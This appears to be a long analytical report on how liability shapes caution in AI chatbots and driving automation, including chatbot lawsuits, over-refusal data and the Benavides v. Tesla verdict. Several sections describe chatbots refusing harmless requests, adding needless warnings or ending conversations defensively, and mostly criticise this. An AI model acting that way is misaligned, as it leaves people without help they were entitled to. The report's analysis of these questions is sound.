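In a lawsuit in April 2026, a woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and had sent them to her family and colleagues. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order seems like ordinary caution, because it restricts one man to protect someone else.

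Her wider demands are harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy or psychological analyses of identifiable people. A ban on such analyses would protect third parties, but it would also prevent ChatGPT from helping a user make sense of a bullying manager. Banning therapy would restrict adults for their own good, including those who have no other help.

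### The verdict against Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a young woman, said that features built to keep her on the apps had damaged her mental health as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages, and put most of the responsibility on Meta.

The case matters to chatbot developers because of how it reached a jury. An earlier ruling in the same group of cases held that social media platforms are not "products" for product liability, but allowed the negligence claims to go ahead. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the court again rejected the companies' defense under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. OpenAI could therefore win its argument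 that ChatGPT is a service and still face a jury over how it designed that service.

The verdict also seems to have made settling more attractive. YouTube settled the next California case in June on confidential terms (Novak Jones, 2026, *Google's YouTube settles case over social media harm to children*), and Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

A social media company can respond to such a verdict by changing its feed or notifications without removing any particular post. A chatbot's developer has fewer such options. It can limit session length or turn off memory of earlier chats, but many of the alleged defects are things the chatbot said, and fixing those means changing what it will say.

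### What companies changed, and when

OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It added parental controls the following month. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI also promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would notify someone an adult user had chosen if the user seemed to need support. The table shows these and other changes alongside other events from the same period.

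| Date | What the company did | Lawsuits | Regulation and other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers | Garcia had sued in October; two Texas families sued in December | Texas's attorney general opened an investigation |
| August 2025 | OpenAI announced plans to improve crisis responses | The Raines sued the same day | 44 attorneys general had just warned AI companies about harm to children |
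| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls and safety alerts to parents | Three more families sued Character.AI | The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry; bereaved parents testified in the Senate |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reissued its rule against tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional | *Garcia* and *Raine* continued | Illinois had banned AI therapy in August |
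| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI | California had passed a law on companion chatbots; US senators had proposed banning them for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to likely minors | Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia | California's law took effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI announced the trusted contact feature | A California court coordinated the ChatGPT cases | Several states were considering chatbot bills |

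The table doesn't establish that lawsuits caused the changes, because the fourth column shows just as much pressure from other sources. A company that feared only Congress, or only bad headlines, might have made the same changes in the same months. OpenAI's announcement on the day of the *Raine* filing also suggests that some of the work had begun before the lawsuit, though OpenAI may well have expected one.

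The restrictions on minors suggest that liability wasn't the only influence on companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths from the early ChatGPT cases, three of them of adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. If expected damages alone had driven the changes, adults should have faced much the same restrictions as teenagers. The companies, like legislators and journalists, paid more attention to children.

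OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025) that it improves its technology "independent of any litigation". It would have a reason to say this whether or not it is true. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but they do allow it in strict liability claims. A company facing both kinds of claim would be unwise to describe a new safeguard as a response to a lawsuit.

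Researchers could compare patients in the military hospitals because some could sue and others couldn't, but chatbots so far offer no similar comparison. OpenAI released its parental controls to ChatGPT users generally, including those in places where nobody had sued, so there is no group without the controls to compare them with. The evidence would be much better if a developer applied a new restriction in only one state, just after a ruling there.

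### Evidence against a general chill

Medical disclaimers have become rarer, although fear of lawsuits would predict the opposite. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for phrases warning that the model was not a doctor or a substitute for one. The share of language models' answers containing such a warning fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models interpreting images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

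A disclaimer is about the easiest way for developers to protect themselves, so if they had been seriously worried about liability for medical answers, they would have kept it. They seem to have decided that users disliked the warnings, or that a general notice elsewhere on the screen was enough. But the study ended before most of the current lawsuits began, so it can't show how developers responded to them. Two of the newer suits concern medical advice, and the disclaimers may return.

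Outright refusals of harmless requests seem to have become rarer too. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models refused well under 1% of harmless requests in its own tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, since *XSTest* deliberately uses misleading wording. Neither test would detect a chatbot that answers so vaguely that the user learns nothing.

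Llama 2 was refusing more than a third of those questions in 2023, before Garcia sued, so developers were evidently overcautious even without lawsuits. Bad publicity and clumsy training probably explain more of the overcaution than lawsuits do.

Developers also tell their models in writing not to be too careful. OpenAI's Model Spec warns against needless refusals and hedging. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats an unhelpful answer as a real downside. The faults it lists include adding unnecessary warnings, citing unlikely harms as a reason to refuse, and being condescending about what users can handle. Anthropic published this five months after the Raines sued OpenAI, so it had time to soften the language.

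OpenAI's rule on medical and legal advice shows how a company can restrict a use in its terms but largely allow it in its product. When OpenAI reissued the rule in October 2025, users widely reported that ChatGPT would no longer discuss their health. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. OpenAI therefore invites medical questions while its terms discourage users from relying on the answers. This gives the company some legal protection and leaves users to decide how far to trust what ChatGPT tells them.

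In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern about mental health. He said this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions for adults. He didn't mention lawsuits. If liability did contribute to the restrictions, pressure from users was strong enough to start reversing them within a couple of months.

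### An adult asks about two medicines

A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. In a good answer, the chatbot tells him that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, suggests asking a pharmacist about a safer painkiller, and explains which symptoms need urgent care. This is caution because it gives him a better option than he had before.

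A chatbot that only tells a user to consult a professional about taking two drugs together has withheld a fact printed on the leaflet. If he can't reach a pharmacist at eleven at night, he has to guess. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question, the chatbot refuses to answer, and taking both drugs causes serious bleeding 2% of the time. If 4,000 people call a pharmacist and avoid the combination, and the other 6,000 guess and a fifth of them take both, there will be 24 serious bleeds.

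Now suppose it answers, and is right 99% of the time. Of the 9,900 people who get the right answer, 2% take both drugs anyway, which causes about four bleeds. The 100 who get a wrong answer all take both, which causes two more. Answering leads to about six bleeds instead of 24. But the developer has a realistic chance of being sued only over the two that followed a wrong answer, so refusing lowers its legal risk but quadruples the number of bleeds. These numbers are invented, and if the chatbot were wrong often enough, answering would cause more bleeds than refusing.

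Refusal makes more sense when a mistake would be severe and hard for the user to detect. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A chatbot could explain why people taper off such drugs and why doing it unsupervised is dangerous, but decline to write the schedule. Declining that part of the request would be caution, because planning a taper takes a doctor who knows the patient's history.

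A referral can also be the most useful part of an answer. In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If his account is right, he needed to be told to see a doctor that day.

### A teenager in distress

A 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she feels hopeless. Nearly everyone would call it caution if the chatbot responded warmly, refused to provide anything that would help her hurt herself, asked whether she was safe, and helped her contact an adult she trusts or a crisis line.

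If the chatbot instead displays a phone number and ends the conversation, the developer has a record that looks good, but the girl is alone again. She has to decide what to do next, although she is the person least able to. This is defensive behaviour, and a jury might ask for it if jurors had heard only about conversations that went on too long.

Alerting her parents against her wishes is paternalistic, but it can be right. The law lets adults make many decisions for children, and serious danger is a good reason to do so. It is difficult to decide how much danger is enough. If every gloomy message led to an alert, teenagers would learn to say nothing, and an alert could make matters worse for a girl whose distress comes from home. The developer has a legal reason to set the threshold low, since parents who weren't told are much more likely to sue than a teenager whose confidence it broke.

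Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s goes furthest. It restricts every teenager on the app to protect the minority who were in danger. The ban was defensible, given what the lawsuits alleged about these characters and how little the company seems to have known about which users were at risk. A similar ban on general-purpose chatbots would be much harder to justify, because teenagers also use them for homework and for questions they are too embarrassed to ask anyone else.

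### An adult makes a risky investment

A woman wants to put $20,000 of her savings into shares of one small biotech company and asks a chatbot to help her compare brokers. The chatbot could point out that a single failed drug trial might wipe out most of the money, ask whether she would need it soon, and then compare the brokers. The warning and the question would take her perhaps a minute, and she may not have considered the risk of a failed trial.

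If an investor says she understands the warning and the chatbot still refuses to help, or repeats the warning in every reply, it is being paternalistic, because the investment is legal and the money is hers. That would not be true if she were investing her father's pension under a power of attorney, because he would bear the loss.

Tort law gives developers little reason to be paternalistic about money, since in America it seldom covers purely financial losses. The pressure comes from rules on investment advice and from consumer protection law, which the states are using in their complaints about bad tax advice. A rough test of whether tort law drives refusals is whether chatbots are noticeably more guarded about health than about money when the stakes for the user are similar. Medical regulation could produce the same pattern, so the comparison would work best between places with similar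 medical rules but different liability rules.

### Free speech and design

Developers argue that these lawsuits threaten free speech. In a brief quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued that the claims in *Garcia* would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech, and compared them to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that might owe millions for a bad conversation about suicide has a reason to stop all conversations about suicide, including lawful ones with adults who are grieving or writing a novel.

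The plaintiffs reply that they object to what the company built. They argue that letting children sign up without an age check is conduct, and so is designing a character to keep them talking. The judge in *Garcia* partly accepted this, allowing the product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

The judge declined to rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Some accounts went further than she did. The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* presents the matter as settled, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the outputs as unprotected because no human intended them. The case settled before she could decide. A widow suing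 OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University is now contesting the same free speech defence in another federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The design argument works well for some remedies that plaintiffs want and badly for others. An age check, a limit on session length, or a rule against a chatbot claiming to be human applies whatever the conversation is about. A requirement to end any conversation about self-harm depends on the subject, even if it is called a design feature. Courts hold doctors liable for negligent advice, so the First Amendment does not rule out every claim based on speech. But a doctor has taken on a particular patient and can ask questions before answering, whereas a rule for ChatGPT would apply to hundreds of millions of people.

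Courts could reduce the chilling effect by being strict about which alternative designs they accept. They could require a plaintiff who proposes a hard stop to show that it would have prevented more harm than it caused, including harm to people it would cut off for no reason. The developer could then defend a chatbot that continued the conversation and handled it well. This test would require evidence about how people fare after a refusal. Developers could collect that evidence, but neither side in these cases has much reason to publish it.

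## Why carmakers keep the driver responsible

Cars are easier to compare than chatbots, because two systems that can drive along the same motorway may have different rules about who must pay attention. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself within set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may watch a film but must take over when the car signals.

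The driver is generally liable for a crash at Level 2 driving automation, and the manufacturer at Level 3. This shift is probably the closest real example of liability determining what a machine leaves to a person, although costs, safety rules and demand also change between the two levels.

### What Drive Pilot would and wouldn't do

Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. According to Mercedes, German law makes a driver who neglects their duties liable together with the vehicle's keeper, and the manufacturer may also be liable if a defect in the car caused the damage. Press reports often went further and said the company accepted liability whenever the system was driving. Mercedes could still expect to bear more of the blame than at Level 2, because it is hard to blame drivers for not watching the road when the law lets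 them watch a film.

According to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT*, a design document written largely in 2019, the system would work only on motorways without intersections, in medium to dense traffic and fair weather. It would not work in tunnels, at toll booths or on roads whose lane markings the sensors couldn't read. The car carried a detailed map of approved routes and checked its position in two independent ways. If the driver pressed the button anywhere else, the system would not activate.

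Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany was 60 km/h until regulators approved 95 km/h at the end of 2024, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports. The American version was limited to 40 mph, according to WardsAuto.

Handovers were designed to be slow. According to JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, the UN standard for these systems gives the driver ten seconds to take control, during which a car travelling at 95 km/h covers about 260 metres. If the driver didn't respond, Drive Pilot would stop the car, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. Mercedes also designed it to handle sudden dangers by itself, even after it had signalled the driver to take over.

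Mercedes built its restriction into the car, but Tesla relied on drivers to follow a similar one for Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes an owner's manual that says the steering feature is only for highways and limited-access roads. But the software let drivers turn the feature on elsewhere.

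The hose model would predict that difference. A carmaker that expects to pay for crashes refuses risky jobs and hands over control carefully, while one that expects the driver to pay can be more permissive. But UN rules required much of Drive Pilot's caution anyway, and a car whose driver is reading a book needs stricter limits regardless of who pays for a crash.

### Back to Level 2

Mercedes and BMW both dropped Level 3 from their revised 2026 flagships. The S-Class no longer offers Drive Pilot, and the 7 Series no longer offers Personal Pilot. BMW had charged €6,000 for Personal Pilot, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The Level 2 package in BMW's iX3 costs €1,450, allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and can stop at red lights in town. heise expected a similar price in the 7 Series. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city traffic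 as well as motorways.

Buyers therefore get a car that does more of the driving, but they must supervise all of it.

When BMW's new system proposes a lane change, the driver approves it by glancing at the side mirror. This is an unusually good approval request because answering it takes almost no effort and makes the driver look where a danger would be. A driver can look and still miss a motorcycle, but the glance is a much better check than a button on the dashboard.

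The two kinds of system also need different permissions. Under the United Nations framework, Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and Regulation 171 covers advanced Level 2 assistance. S&P Global, a market research company, compares the two regulations.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 |
| Driver's job | Take over when asked | Supervise throughout |
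| What it allows | Eyes-off driving at up to 130 km/h, with automated lane changes | Hands-free motorway driving, with lane changes that the system starts |
| After approval | Each country must also change its own law | Makers can introduce it widely |
| Reach | Mainly Germany, with the Czech Republic and Croatia among the few others to adapt their law | 60 countries for BMW's system |

The figure of 60 countries comes from electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. A carmaker that leaves the driver responsible can therefore sell one system in many markets without waiting for each legislature to decide who counts as the driver.

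### How much of the retreat was about liability

The companies stress other reasons. BMW cited limited benefit to customers, and its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. Mercedes also found little interest among buyers, and told WardsAuto that certifying Level 3 state by state in the US was complicated. Stellantis, which shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, blamed cost, the difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest.

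S&P Global gives liability more weight, listing heavier legal exposure among the reasons it expects Level 3 to grow more slowly than Level 2 until 2030. The companies' silence on the subject proves little, since admitting that they wanted to avoid liability would be bad advertising and damaging evidence in court.

Even so, the commercial explanation is convincing. Few people will pay €6,000 for a system that lets them read in German traffic jams but keeps switching itself off. Mercedes is also working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and testing driverless S-Class taxis in Abu Dhabi. Both would expose it to more liability than Drive Pilot did, so avoiding liability doesn't seem to be its overriding aim.

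Some invented figures suggest that the cost of ordinary crashes wasn't decisive. Suppose a Level 3 car drives itself for 20,000 km over its life, causes injuries at a rate of one per 10 million km, and each injury costs the maker €200,000. The maker can expect to pay €400 per car, a small part of the €6,000 price. A rare, enormous verdict is a bigger problem for a product that sells in small numbers. A $243 million judgment comes to about $24,000 per car if the maker has sold 10,000 cars, but $243 per car if it has sold a million.

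Liability also raises the other costs. According to WardsAuto, turning Mercedes's new system into a Level 3 one would mainly require backup steering, braking and power. At Level 2 the driver is the backup, so the maker doesn't have to pay for these systems. Engineers would want them even if nobody could sue, because a driver who is reading can't catch a sudden failure. Liability more clearly explains the need for new national laws, which have to settle who is responsible.

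Liability therefore probably explains much of why the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters, and some of the cost of crossing it. It seems to explain less of why two companies dropped their Level 3 systems in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate its share, because no carmaker has sold the same Level 3 system in two otherwise similar markets with different liability rules.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

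A carmaker that stays at Level 2 can still face an enormous verdict, as Tesla did in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system capped his speed at 45 mph because the road wasn't a highway, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake.

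McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him or brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

McGee admitted that driving safely was his job and that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. But he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

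Both sides accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla had a better chance to prevent it in the three months before. Autopilot locks out drivers who ignore repeated warnings, and it had locked McGee out 23 times since he bought the car. He often got round the lockout by parking briefly and setting off again. Tesla's records showed this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

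Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go ahead. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The warning claim survived in part because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025).

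The plaintiffs said the car should also have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's own controls. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with other business groups in support of Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

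That objection is fair to raise against the braking proposal, but it doesn't apply to the block on unsuitable roads. The block looks easy to add because the car had already recognised the type of road when it set the 45 mph limit. It is less certain that a block would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

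In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

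Besides a new trial, the appeal could end in several ways, and the amounts differ greatly.

| Result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Florida's cap limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| The Constitution limits punitive damages to the size of that share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
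| The court removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The cap would also make blaming the driver more valuable. Under the current judgment, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee saves Tesla about $1.3 million. If punitive damages were three times Tesla's share, each point would save about $5.2 million.

### What the "supervised" label is worth

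The driver's duty to supervise still protected Tesla from most of the compensatory damages. Florida generally uses several liability, where each party pays only for its own share of the fault, so McGee's 67% share reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million.

Relying on the label protects a carmaker fairly well against claims by its own customers, but much less against claims by the people they hit. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. A driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most states.

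The $200 million in punitive damages was more than twice the $86 million that the label saved Tesla. Besides the crash itself, the jury heard about Tesla's marketing, earlier crashes and its handling of data. A company that gave its system a modest name and monitored drivers properly might keep most of the label's protection. One verdict is also weak evidence of how juries generally decide, which researchers have tested in experiments.

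Tesla and the Chamber argue that verdicts like this will make companies abandon useful safety features, because offering one invites a lawsuit for not offering another. So far, carmakers are expanding Level 2 rather than retreating from it, and S&P Global expects it to become the mainstream form of automation by 2030. But the verdict is recent and an appeal court might still overturn it, so companies may be waiting before they change anything.

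A change in the law could also restore the label's protection. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Do cars switch off to shift the blame?

A common accusation, which has some basis in fact, is that Tesla's software switches itself off just before a crash so that the company can say the driver was in control. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. In McGee's crash, it shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 46 metres from the Tahoe.

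These figures don't show a motive, because a system may stop working when it finally detects something it can't handle. Collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes and automatic braking intervened in about half, so the cars were reacting to the danger, but far too late.

Switching off would also be a poor way to hide a crash from regulators, because NHTSA's reporting order covers serious crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Switching off also did not lead the jury in *Benavides* to clear Tesla.

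The public can check less than the regulator can. The order, as amended in June 2025, lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, which Consumer Reports criticizes in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Access to the records can matter more than when the system switched off. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash didn't exist, but an outside researcher recovered it.

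The regulator's more serious criticism concerns the minutes before a crash. In the crashes with video, the hazard would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. Detailed data existed for eleven of the 16 crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine got no warning to pay attention until the last minute, and four of those got none at all on their final stretch with Autopilot, because they had passed the car's test of attention without paying attention.

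NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a larger review, reached a similar conclusion. Investigators examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. They judged Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with very loose limits on using the system. Tesla had recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks.

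The same review describes a different kind of handover that may be more dangerous. In 55 of the crashes reviewed in detail, the driver seems to have accidentally turned off the automatic steering by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. When the driver steered, rival systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed without further input.

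If a company uses a last-second handover to put the fault on the driver, it is shifting blame, whatever the engineers intended. The driver can't do much in one second. Drive Pilot gave drivers a real chance to take over because it allowed them ten seconds and didn't rely on them in an emergency.

### Britain and Germany

According to JURIST's commentary, American law leaves open whether the driver is criminally responsible when a Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over and crashes three seconds later. A prosecutor might still charge the driver, and a carmaker's promise in a manual or press release doesn't bind the court.

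Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible when an authorised car is driving itself. The Act protects the person at the controls, called the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how the car drives. This protection continues through a transition period after the car asks them to take over, and the car must be able to handle the situation safely if they don't. A company, designated the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for the car's driving. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and becomes responsible for the driving when the transition period ends.

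The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims of a self-driving car accident and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

German law lets a Level 3 driver look away from the road but doesn't give the driver comparable immunity. It protects victims by making the vehicle's keeper liable for most injuries the car causes, even without fault, and by requiring insurance to cover that liability. The victim usually doesn't need to prove a defect, though the insurer may pursue the manufacturer afterwards. Drive Pilot was used mostly in Germany, so Mercedes's exposure was smaller than the phrase "the manufacturer is liable" suggests. That is another reason to doubt that liability alone ended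 Drive Pilot.

The British rule would make a last-second handover nearly useless for shifting criminal blame to the driver, because the driver's responsibility wouldn't return in time. The rule doesn't protect someone supervising a Level 2 car, who remains the driver throughout. A maker that finds the duties of an authorised entity too heavy can avoid them by selling a Level 2 system.

### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

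Driverless taxis show that companies will accept full responsibility when the reward is large enough. Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and later expanded to several other American cities. It can still blame another motorist for a crash, but it can't shift responsibility to a driver in its own car.

A carmaker takes on real risk when no driver is responsible for the car. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

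A taxi company gains far more from automation than a carmaker does from selling a €6,000 option, because it no longer pays a driver for every hour on the road. In the hose model, this means the company loses much more profit by refusing the job, so it will accept a much larger expected bill before it refuses. Waymo's cars still request human help, for instance when roadworks make it unclear which lane is open, but the requests go to Waymo's own remote staff rather than the passenger.

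## How jurors assign fault after a machine hands over to a person

Most AI agents ask their users for help, whereas Waymo's taxis ask the company's staff. How much that saves the developer depends on how jurors divide the fault. The jury in the Tesla case assigned 67% of it to the driver, but one verdict could easily be unusual. Researchers have asked several hundred ordinary people similar questions, mostly using short written scenarios.

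### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame when the technology fails, even if they had little control over it. This can protect the technology without anyone intending it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the crew never recovered from the stall. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane.

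The official French report discussed the cockpit's warnings and the crew's training as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A developer could similarly argue that an agent worked correctly because it asked for approval before it deleted a folder, and that the user who approved the deletion was at fault.

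The crash illustrates the idea but is a poor test of it. Elish herself says the pilots at first had enough time and knowledge to recover, so they deserved some of the blame, and it is hard to say how much would be too much. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and the story became public only after months of inquiries.

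Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, claiming that a "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users and contractors. That is a prediction about courts, and it needs evidence about how jurors think.

### Avery's crashes and bail decision

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, recruited Americans eligible for jury service. In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 short accident reports. In each one, a car's AI told the driver to take over, and the car later crashed. Avery varied how recently the driver had been in control, how difficult the situation was and how soon the crash followed. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault. Two more groups of 30 compared the driver with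 the AI's developers or with the company that created it.

Another experiment concerned a judge who, on the advice of either an AI or a human expert, set bail at $40,000 when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant, a 26-year-old Black man, couldn't pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later suspected racial bias.

| Who received control | Compared with | Extra information | People | Average score |
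|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The AI | None | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The AI's developers | None | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The company that created the AI | None | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge | The AI | None | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge | A human expert | None | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge | The AI | None (repeat) | 40 | 38.3 |
| Judge | The AI | Research on handovers | 40 | 49.4 |

Low scores mean that people mostly blamed whoever received control. The ends of the scale express certainty about who was to blame, not percentages of fault, so a score of 12.5 doesn't mean that a jury would make the driver pay 87.5% of the damages.

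The results for cars look more one-sided than they should because in half of the sixteen reports, the crash came at least ten minutes after the handover. In one, the driver had been driving for an hour, so blaming them is hardly evidence of bias. In the most revealing report, the AI had driven for hours, heavy rain blocked its sensors, and the car crashed moments after the driver took over. Participants still blamed the driver more than the AI. They also tended to blame the driver more than the developers, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Avery corrected for testing sixteen reports.

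Another 35 people each read one report and answered questions about fault, proximate cause, legal liability and several related ideas. They gave much the same answer whichever term the question used. They also leaned towards saying that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence on the AI's side, with an average of 66 on a scale where 50 meant "unsure". Jurors following their instincts might therefore accept that defence more readily than courts usually do.

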